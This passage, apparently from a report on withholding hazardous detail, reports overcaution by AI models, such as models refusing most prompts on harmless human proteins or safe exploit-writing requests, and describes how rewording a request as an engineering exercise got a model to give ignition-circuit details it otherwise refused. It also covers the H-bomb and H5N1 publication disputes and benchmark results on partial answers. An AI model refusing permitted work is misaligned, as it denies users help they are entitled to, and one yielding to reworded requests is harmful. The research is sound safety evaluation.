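They then compared ways to redact the messages on 405 scenarios they had not used for development. Blanket redaction removes every sensitive value it detects. Their system, RECONS, first checks whether the recipient may have the value. If not, it encrypts the value, replaces it with an invented one, rewrites the passage, or deletes it. In the table, leakage is the share of values that should have been hidden from a recipient but were not.

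| Method | Leakage | Authorized disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS leaked about as much as blanket redaction but preserved more than four times as many authorized disclosures. Blanket redaction presumably preserved 20.5% of them only because it failed to detect those values. The 0.0% in the first row is odd, since authorized agents should have received nearly everything without redaction. The second column may therefore measure something narrower than whether those agents received the information.

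The gap between 20.5% and 94.1% also rests on little data. There were only 303 authorized disclosures, all from 10 of the 405 scenarios. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution against treating the gap as a precise estimate.

Nearly all the improvement over blanket redaction comes from having a list of what is permitted, rather than from considering the recipient, at least in scenarios where so few disclosures are authorized. In another test, they replaced the recipient check with a fixed list of the fields that each scenario permits, regardless of who receives them. This version kept 100% of the authorized disclosures, and leakage rose only to 29.81%.

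These choices matter only for information that the system detects, but RECONS never flagged 95.5% of the values it leaked. Values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, leaked 55.7% of the time. The rate was 23.3% for values with a fixed format, such as account numbers, and 17.6% for names, addresses and similar details.

RECONS included a language model to look for sensitive meaning. In a small development trial, this model found 39 of 40 protected values and raised no false alarms on 20 controls. In the full test, however, RECONS failed to remove more than half of the values of this kind.

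## Research on weapons and pathogens: publishing with the details left out

Language models often leave a sensitive fact in a text because they do not recognise it. Governments and scientific journals that considered cutting details from work on weapons and pathogens had less trouble recognising what was sensitive, because experts read each text and picked out the dangerous passages. They had more trouble keeping the details secret when other people could find or work them out, and getting the details to researchers who needed them.

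These cases resemble an AI provider's problem more closely than patient records do, because the withheld details were hazardous. But there are only a few cases, and nobody ran a controlled test of how much of the withheld information a reader could recover.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. An editor sent a copy to the US Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons, and asked the magazine not to publish it. The next day, according to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), they said they wanted to block only the restricted portions and offered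 to help rewrite them so that the magazine could publish the article.

The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on nuclear weapon design as "born secret", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Such information is classified from the moment someone conceives it, and only the Department of Energy can declassify it.

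Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that scattered facts could become dangerous when combined. Warren largely agreed. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and the physicist Hans Bethe swore that he knew of no public source for them. Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. To show what skill can do, he cited G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. But the example also helps the other side, because it suggests how much an expert could learn from whatever parts of Morland's article the government allowed to be printed.

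Warren worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and he considered further delay worthwhile. He did not think the article would enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought readers would lose little from the deletions. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, wanted the article to demonstrate that official secrecy did not work, and a version without the details would have been much weaker evidence of that.

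Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered to have a panel of mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, review the disputed deletions. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed the idea and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Warren had said he would issue the injunction if either side declined, and he issued it that day.

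The secret came out anyway. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that they said revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter and several others threatened to do the same. The government gave up, and the case was dismissed on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit). The magazine printed the article in November. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees so far.

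The ban lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine never published a redacted version, so we can't know what readers would have inferred from one. But the lawsuit itself showed other people that the secret was within reach. Warren confirmed in his published opinion that the article was more accurate and complete than anything in print, and everyone knew that a freelance writer had put it together.

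The Argonne letter also casts doubt on Warren's finding that the key concepts were not public. He may have been wrong, or the published sources may have meant little to anyone who did not already know what to look for. If the second explanation is right, the government was protecting the work of selecting and combining facts more than the facts themselves. The AI agents that identified interviewees from their descriptions of their work also selected and combined facts, though their task was much easier.

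### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups but did not realise the results could be misused until the papers reached the journals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

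The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus.

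The board thought the main finding was worth publishing on its own. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and health authorities could start preparing without knowing how the two groups had adapted the virus. The board's members explained this in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They acknowledged that they were asking scientists to give up the basic practice of describing experiments fully enough for others to repeat them.

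The recommendation was not binding. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals agreed to consider it only if flu researchers and the people who track the virus had a way to get the full details. The government began working on one.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. According to the WHO's report, knowledgeable scientists would not find it difficult to work out what was missing, because the two groups had not used novel methods. This is an example of the residual context problem, in which a specialist who knows the result and the usual techniques may not need the methods section.

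However, this was an opinion, not a measurement. The participants had access to the full papers, which can make a gap look easier to fill than it is, and some had been directly involved in the work. A fair test would have been to give the redacted versions to specialists who had never seen the originals. The WHO's report also does not estimate how many people had the necessary knowledge or how long they would need. Even an imperfect redaction might have slowed someone with less training.

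The participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers because health authorities needed the information urgently. They preferred to publish the papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

### Why there was no way to share the missing details

The participants in Geneva could not say who should receive the details or which organisation should decide. They also doubted that the details would stay confidential once laboratories in many countries had them. An editorial in Nature, summarised in KFF Health News' *Additional Discussion Needed Before Final Decision Made*, concluded that such a system would be "impossible to set up on any relevant timescale".

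US law made it harder to publish research with the details left out. Government policy was to leave basic research open or, in rare cases, to classify it, with nothing in between. Basic research is exempt from export controls only if scientists can share it freely. According to the Congressional Research Service, research loses this exemption if the government funds it and requires a security review before publication. A scientist might then need a licence even to discuss it with a foreign colleague inside the United States.

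Restricting access might also have led countries where H5N1 was spreading to stop sending virus samples. Under an agreement that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries send in samples of flu viruses and in return share in the benefits of the research. The affected countries might have seen restricted access as a breach of that agreement.

When the board met again in late March 2012, officials told it they were still looking for a mechanism. The government was in effect trying to create an institution in the time it takes to publish a paper, and in November the board reported that no mechanism existed.

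### The second vote

At its March meeting, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It also heard from the two scientists, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

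The majority did not think the revised papers would enable misuse in the near term, because neither group's virus appeared to be both airborne and highly lethal in ferrets. They thought the details might help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate with it less.

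The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately. From the data, his modified virus seemed to them as harmful as the natural one. They expected the health benefits to come slowly, if at all, because existing surveillance could not catch a dangerous new strain before it spread, and wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

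Both sides had read the same papers and heard the same briefing. The NSABB later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". One of the dissenters complained to NIH that the review process was flawed.

The board's majority based the reversal on a lower estimate of the danger and a higher estimate of the benefits, not on a finding that redaction had failed. The argument that experts could fill the gaps came from Geneva. The majority still favored withholding some details, and advised that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus both airborne and highly lethal. The whole board, including the dissenters, still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with selected researchers, because it expected more papers like these.

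NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government was using export-control laws to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to Science, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that also reports news. Nature published Kawaoka's study in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

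The details therefore stayed out of print for about half a year after the board's first recommendation became public. During that time, anyone could read in official statements that two laboratories had made the virus spread between mammals and, after the Geneva meeting, that they had used familiar methods. A capable laboratory would have learned that an attempt was likely to succeed, which the board had said was uncertain before.

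Nature's editors decided afterwards not to consider redacting key details from future papers or limiting those details to selected readers. The US government instead tried to catch such research earlier, with a March 2012 policy that required agencies to review the projects they fund for dangerous uses. NIH found 785 projects involving the pathogens and toxins listed in the policy and judged 10 to be of concern, seven of them on influenza. If other precautions are not enough, an agency can classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily.

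### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and this was the first new type in more than 40 years. The team believed that no available antitoxin worked against it. The Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on the discovery but left out one item, the toxin's genetic sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported at the time that the team feared someone could use the sequence to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed.

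Arnon asked for the omission and the editors agreed, according to KNKX (2014). His team had consulted officials at several government agencies, though the agencies may have been less involved than this suggests. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter to the journal, Korch (2014) pointed out that at least one body had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set conditions on publication. David Relman, a microbiologist who had sat on the advisory board in the H5N1 case, reviewed the decision for the journal. He called it "responsible and prudent" in WGBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details on a Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014).

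Fouchier, whose own paper had been at the centre of the earlier dispute, asked why the team had not waited for an antitoxin. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told the reporter Helen Branswell that the editors thought the discovery was important enough for scientists to know about. The journal planned to add the sequence once there was an antitoxin.

The published papers reported that the toxin existed, where it had come from, and that existing treatments apparently did not work, which a doctor with an unusual case of botulism could use. Withholding the genetic sequence was probably a much stronger redaction than the one proposed for the flu papers, because a reader cannot reconstruct a long string of exact letters from a description of what the toxin does or from general knowledge of the field. The sequence would stay secret only as long as nobody else with access to the bacterium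 published it.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration did publish it, in December 2014, about 14 months after the first papers. No published study had yet found an antitoxin that worked, although the agency may have known about unpublished results. The following year, according to CIDRAP, researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin and that it was less of a threat than the California team had believed. One of the CDC researchers guessed that the California team had tested it against a weaker batch of antitoxin.

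The main reason for withholding the sequence turned out to be mistaken. That does not make the decision unreasonable, since the team had to act on the evidence it had, and 14 months without the sequence did no obvious harm. But withholding it probably made the original claim harder for other scientists to check. When a redaction removes the evidence that something is dangerous, a mistake about the danger can take longer to correct.

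### Restricted access through IBBIS

In 2025, a company and a non-profit organisation set up the mechanism that the advisory board had asked for in 2012. On 2 October that year, Science published a paper by Microsoft researchers and partners on how companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. In a computer-based study, the researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening missed.

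The team started the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential while working with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on a fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until software makers have repaired it. The team delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the improved screening software.

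Some of the advisers they consulted about publication wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The team decided to publish the paper but give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want access must give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

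This answers most of the questions that the Geneva meeting had left open. The arrangement also includes plans to declassify material when the risk subsides and to move it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

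The circumstances were also easier than in 2012. The team had nearly two years to prepare, while the flu papers were already at the journals when the government started looking for a way to share the details selectively. The DNA companies, which were among those that most needed the details, had been partners from early on and could improve their screening before anyone else knew about the weakness. In 2012, public health laboratories around the world would have needed access at short notice, and a government would have had to arrange it.

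A reader of the published paper still learns that the weakness existed and what sort of tool exposed it, which could encourage someone to look for similar weaknesses. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the paper also reports that updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after such tools have altered them. Much of the protection therefore comes from the software update, and would be weaker at any company that had not installed it. The withheld data have no fixed release date.

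Restricted access also has weaknesses. The committee can approve the wrong person, a non-disclosure agreement cannot retrieve a leaked file, and someone has to run the system for as long as the material stays dangerous. But restricted access removes a conflict present in the flu case, where any detail the journals cut to stop an attacker would also have been missing for the people preparing for a pandemic.

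Biosecurity experts have since proposed similar controls for AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with checks on users' identities and whether they have a legitimate purpose. It argues that this would also make use of the tools easier to oversee. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses this framework alongside a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data. An AI provider that gives everyone the same partial answer doesn't have to check users, but it has to withhold the details from vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

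## Safe-completions: answering dual-use questions without the operational detail

OpenAI has used safe-completion, its training method for partial answers, since it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It developed the method to replace refusal training, which teaches a model either to answer a request in full or to decline it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model's response depend on the wording of the request. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same details of an electrical circuit for igniting a material used in fireworks. The model gave full specifications when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light". Someone with harmful intent could therefore have obtained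 the details by using the first wording.

The problem is worst for dual-use questions, because it is often impossible to tell from the request what the user intends. A company that relies on refusal training has to choose between refusing whole topics, such as virology, and sometimes giving a dangerous person a full answer.

With safe-completion, the model's response depends on what the answer would contain. When given the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to provide the figures. It recommended official standards, manufacturers' documentation and a licensed professional, and offered to set out the calculation with symbols instead of numbers. A legitimate professional could still get the figures elsewhere, though it would take some time.

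OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of commonly known methods. Intent still matters if the user states it. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even questions it would answer in general terms for anyone else.

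### How the training works

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of good answers. Each safety topic has a written policy. To produce the examples, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and asks a reasoning model to consult the policy when answering. Another model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, without the policy, together with the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

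OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, to teach models when to comply and when to refuse. For safe-completion, the examples show a full answer if the question is harmless and a high-level answer without operational detail if the content is restricted. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, they show a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one. One grader gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. An answer that complies fully with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline violation gets something in between. Another grader gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward r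 is

r = h × s

The table applies this formula to four possible answers to a dual-use question, with invented scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with operational detail | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The same overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

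Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a low score on either keeps the reward low, so the full answer earns nothing and the bare refusal earns little. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. The formula is less strict than that, as the last row shows, because a model can earn more by including a borderline detail that makes the answer much more helpful. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

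Both graders receive only the prompt and the final answer, so hazardous detail in the model's reasoning does not reduce its reward. The provider has to keep that detail from users in some other way.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training. They also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training.

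The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on the others. The model trained this way did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

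In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety education or general guidance scores 2, so a model could gain a point on malicious prompts by adding such advice to its refusals, without answering more of the question.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by roughly 0.5 points and left safety about the same. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can say more about a hazardous subject without becoming less safe, at least as OpenAI's own policy defines safety.

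The unsafe answers that remained were also less serious. A grader that had not seen the policy rated the potential harm of each one, placing 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so seriously harmful answers fell even more as a share of all answers. These figures compare two quite different models, but the results of the controlled comparison were in the same direction.

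Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders. Yuan and colleagues recruited them to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and assigned three to five reviewers to each set of comparisons. The reviewers did not know which model had written an answer and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
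|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer preferred as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers still considered one in ten of GPT-5's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. They had a good record on office work, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a paragraph about a pathogen would help a weapons maker. The experiments measured whether answers complied with a policy and seemed safe, but none tested whether a determined reader could work out the withheld details from a partial answer.

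### Safe-completion in later OpenAI models

OpenAI still uses safe-completions. Its safety approach for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for GPT-5, according to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure for difficult prompts, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the card for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addendum to the Astra card.

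The Astra card gives these results for biology. They come from the model alone, without the separate monitors that can block an answer.

| Type of prompt | Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | Not refused needlessly | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

On dual-use prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 8.9% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra, while needless refusals rose slightly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that across safety topics, Astra gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting that can be switched on in high-risk situations. With this setting, Astra gives safe-completions on a wider set of dual-use biology prompts. It scored 97.7% with the setting on.

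The safe completion rate is the share of responses that OpenAI's policy allows, which, despite the name, includes flat refusals. A model that refused every dual-use question would score 100%. Astra's 97.0% therefore does not show how many of its answers were partial or how much they revealed.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a similar gap in an outside test. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The refusals include "soft" ones, in which the model replies but does not really answer. Astra gave some kind of answer to the other 17.1%, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers vary considerably in risk.

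OpenAI is less concerned about a single biology answer getting past one of its defences, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. That is plausible for someone without laboratory experience. But if harm depends on help accumulated over many answers, partial answers could contribute to it too. OpenAI acknowledges in its analysis of cyberattacks that a user can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful. A test that grades each answer separately would not detect this.

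Much of the burden of withholding detail falls on legitimate experts. Under normal access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check that a software flaw is real. For vetted organisations in the Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%. OpenAI has a similar programme for life-science organisations. These programmes, like the arrangement at IBBIS for the Microsoft data, give selected people details that others do not get.

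### When a general answer is still unsafe

OpenAI's approach assumes that a high-level answer is safer than a detailed one. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested this assumption on 20 models from several companies. It used 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students confirmed that nearly all the versions matched their labels. Because the task stays the same within a set, comparing a model's answers shows whether it responds to the user's apparent purpose or only to the topic.

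Uppaal and colleagues then sorted the answers to the dual-use prompts by type. Some discussed the original topic in general terms, some gave a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and some answered the original request directly. Refusals were too rare to analyse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the harmfulness of each answer.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
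| General answer on the original topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Multiplying each share by its unsafe rate suggests that about a third of all answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe. At least as many of the unsafe answers were general as direct.

General answers can be unsafe because information other than steps and quantities can also be useful. For example, if someone asks how ticket inspections work on a railway, an answer saying that inspectors rarely board the last train on Sundays tells a fare dodger enough, even without instructions. Uppaal and colleagues make the same point about answers that leave out procedures but still explain mechanisms or reveal weak points. A safer task in the railway example would be finding the cheapest valid ticket. That answer can be as specific as the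 user likes, because its details don't help anyone avoid the fare.

The results for different kinds of task fit this explanation. Models were most consistently safe when the user asked for a plan or procedure, where the danger is obvious. They did much worse when the user wanted an explanation or help with troubleshooting. By subject, they were least consistently safe on dangerous substances and private data, though their answers on dangerous substances also scored well for usefulness.

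The dual-use rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), another benchmark, fails even an incomplete answer if it leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal". Naming a specific method or chemical can be enough to fail if it greatly narrows the search. An answer passes if a wrongdoer would still have to supply all the key steps. A recipe would still fail with its quantities deleted. Judge Warren had a similar worry in the hydrogen bomb case, that publication could help a country avoid dead ends.

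### How far the finding holds

The models chose which type of answer to give, so each row of the table covers different prompts, and the figures do not show that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous. A model may well give general answers to the questions that look most dangerous and direct answers to those that look harmless. General answers would then have a high unsafe rate even if each was safer than a direct answer to the same question. The difference between 58.1% and 52.1% is small enough that this could explain it.

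The low rate for reframed answers has the same weakness, since reframing may be easiest when a harmless task is close to the original request. The rate is also low partly by definition, because an answer counts as reframed only if the new task is safer, and failed attempts may be counted in another row. A fairer test would make each model answer every prompt in all three ways and compare the results.

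Despite these objections, the results still show that being general did not make an answer safe, since more than half of the general answers failed. That conclusion depends on the grader. To check the grader, Uppaal and colleagues had four computer science students rate one model's answers to 120 prompts for harm, on a scale from 0 to 3. On average, the grader rated answers to benign and malicious prompts 0.08 points less harmful than the students did, and answers to dual-use prompts 0.71 points less harmful. The paper describes the grader as close to human level, which is true overall, but this section is about dual-use prompts.

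If the students were right, the grader was too lenient and the true unsafe rates are higher than the table shows. This would strengthen the finding about general answers. It could weaken the case for reframing, because the grader may have been most lenient towards answers that looked constructive. But the students were not experts in weapons or pathogens, and they may have overrated the danger of information found in any textbook.

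### Rewording the same question

Safe-completion is supposed to make the outcome depend less on wording. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by wording each dual-use prompt in five equivalent ways. On average, a model answered all five versions safely for 53.2% of the prompts, all five unsafely for 21.4%, and some safely and others unsafely for the remaining 25.4%. A user who tried all five versions would therefore have received at least one unsafe answer for nearly half of the prompts.

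This is the same problem as document-level leakage, with wordings in place of items. If about a third of answers are unsafe and the failures were independent, all five wordings would get safe answers only about 13% of the time. The actual figure of 53.2% is much higher because failures cluster by question, with some questions answered safely in every wording and others in none. Some of the mixed results may also be due to chance rather than wording, because most of the models generate text partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. This variation is still a risk for a provider, since a user can ask again.

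These are averages over 20 models, many of which are small or did not have OpenAI's training, so they do not test safe-completion directly. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for safe and helpful answers, at 0.56 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.42. It scored 0.63 on dual-use prompts.

To find out why models failed, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models usually chose a full answer, so they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although its original answers had included unsafe detail. This second kind of failure suggests that a further check of the draft could help, because the model can already identify when to limit an answer or refuse. But asking a model to choose from a list may make it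 more cautious than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

Safe partial answers can still be helpful. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer was on average only 0.04 less helpful on a 0-to-1 scale. However, the helpfulness grader tended to give lower scores than the students did, and Uppaal and colleagues warn against relying on small differences.

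### Partial answers to biology questions

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) looked at how often models give partial answers to biology researchers. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The task stays the same within each set, but the protein changes from a harmless human one, to one from a serious pathogen, to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The third prompt in each set is the dual-use one. It has a legitimate research purpose, so a helpful answer is not necessarily a mistake.

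Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times. Three other language models sorted most of the answers into categories. An answer counted as partial compliance if it addressed the task but left out something substantial and included explicit caveats. The table shows the results for six models on the dual-use prompts, excluding a few answers that were empty or off topic.

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Refused or deflected |
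|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 96.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and answered at least 10% of them in part. A test that counts only refusals would group these models with Amazon Nova Pro, which answered almost everything in full.

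The Claude result probably reflects filters that block whole answers more than anything the model wrote. The GPT-5.5 result is more surprising, because OpenAI developed safe-completion, yet the model rarely gave a partial answer. It also refused 57.9% of the prompts about harmless human proteins. OpenAI's policy or its monitors may treat this kind of protein work as too risky even for a partial answer. Training a model to give partial answers does not mean users will get them on the most sensitive subjects.

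Models also give partial answers for reasons other than deliberate redaction. The nine models gave 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, and the judges attributed only 175 of these (32.4%) to safety policy, biosecurity or possible misuse. The judges could also cite missing information or a task beyond the model's ability, so many of the other answers may have been incomplete for such reasons.

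On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the time, so its many partial answers to dual-use prompts look like a deliberate compromise between refusing and answering fully. DeepSeek R1 refused only 14.7% of the time, which makes it less likely that its partial answers reflect careful judgment about risk.

All these rates depend on the instructions given with the prompt. Weidener and colleagues told every model to answer "as completely as possible". When they tried other instructions on five of the models, the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because of an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

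The study did not measure what the partial answers contained. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that the category could include anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards something harmless. Gemini's 64.3% could therefore represent very good or very poor redaction. They plan to examine the content in the next version of the benchmark.

### Partial help with cybersecurity tasks

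Researchers can measure partial help more directly in cybersecurity, because they can check whether the work succeeds. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides tasks into safe and risky phases and counts only validated successes. At one of its thresholds for what counts as risky, three open-weight models completed 62–68% of the safe work but also 59–64% of the risky work, so they redacted very little.

Five of the seven closed models completed no risky work, but this was because they refused every request for a proof-of-concept exploit, including 157 of the 587 requests that the benchmark counted as safe. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to 37.6% of the safe requests and succeeded at 78.1% of those, so it completed about 29% of all the safe requests. The other two closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, completed 41.4% and 21.6% of the risky work, respectively.

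A perfect partial answer would do all the safe work and none of the risky work, and no model came close to that at the first threshold. The results change considerably with the threshold. At another threshold, Opus 5.5 completed 66.2% of the safe work, more than the open-weight DeepSeek model did.

Models also differed widely in how much work they did before refusing. On a long task, a model may therefore provide something useful before it refuses.

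## Biology assistants: checking whether a redaction removed anything

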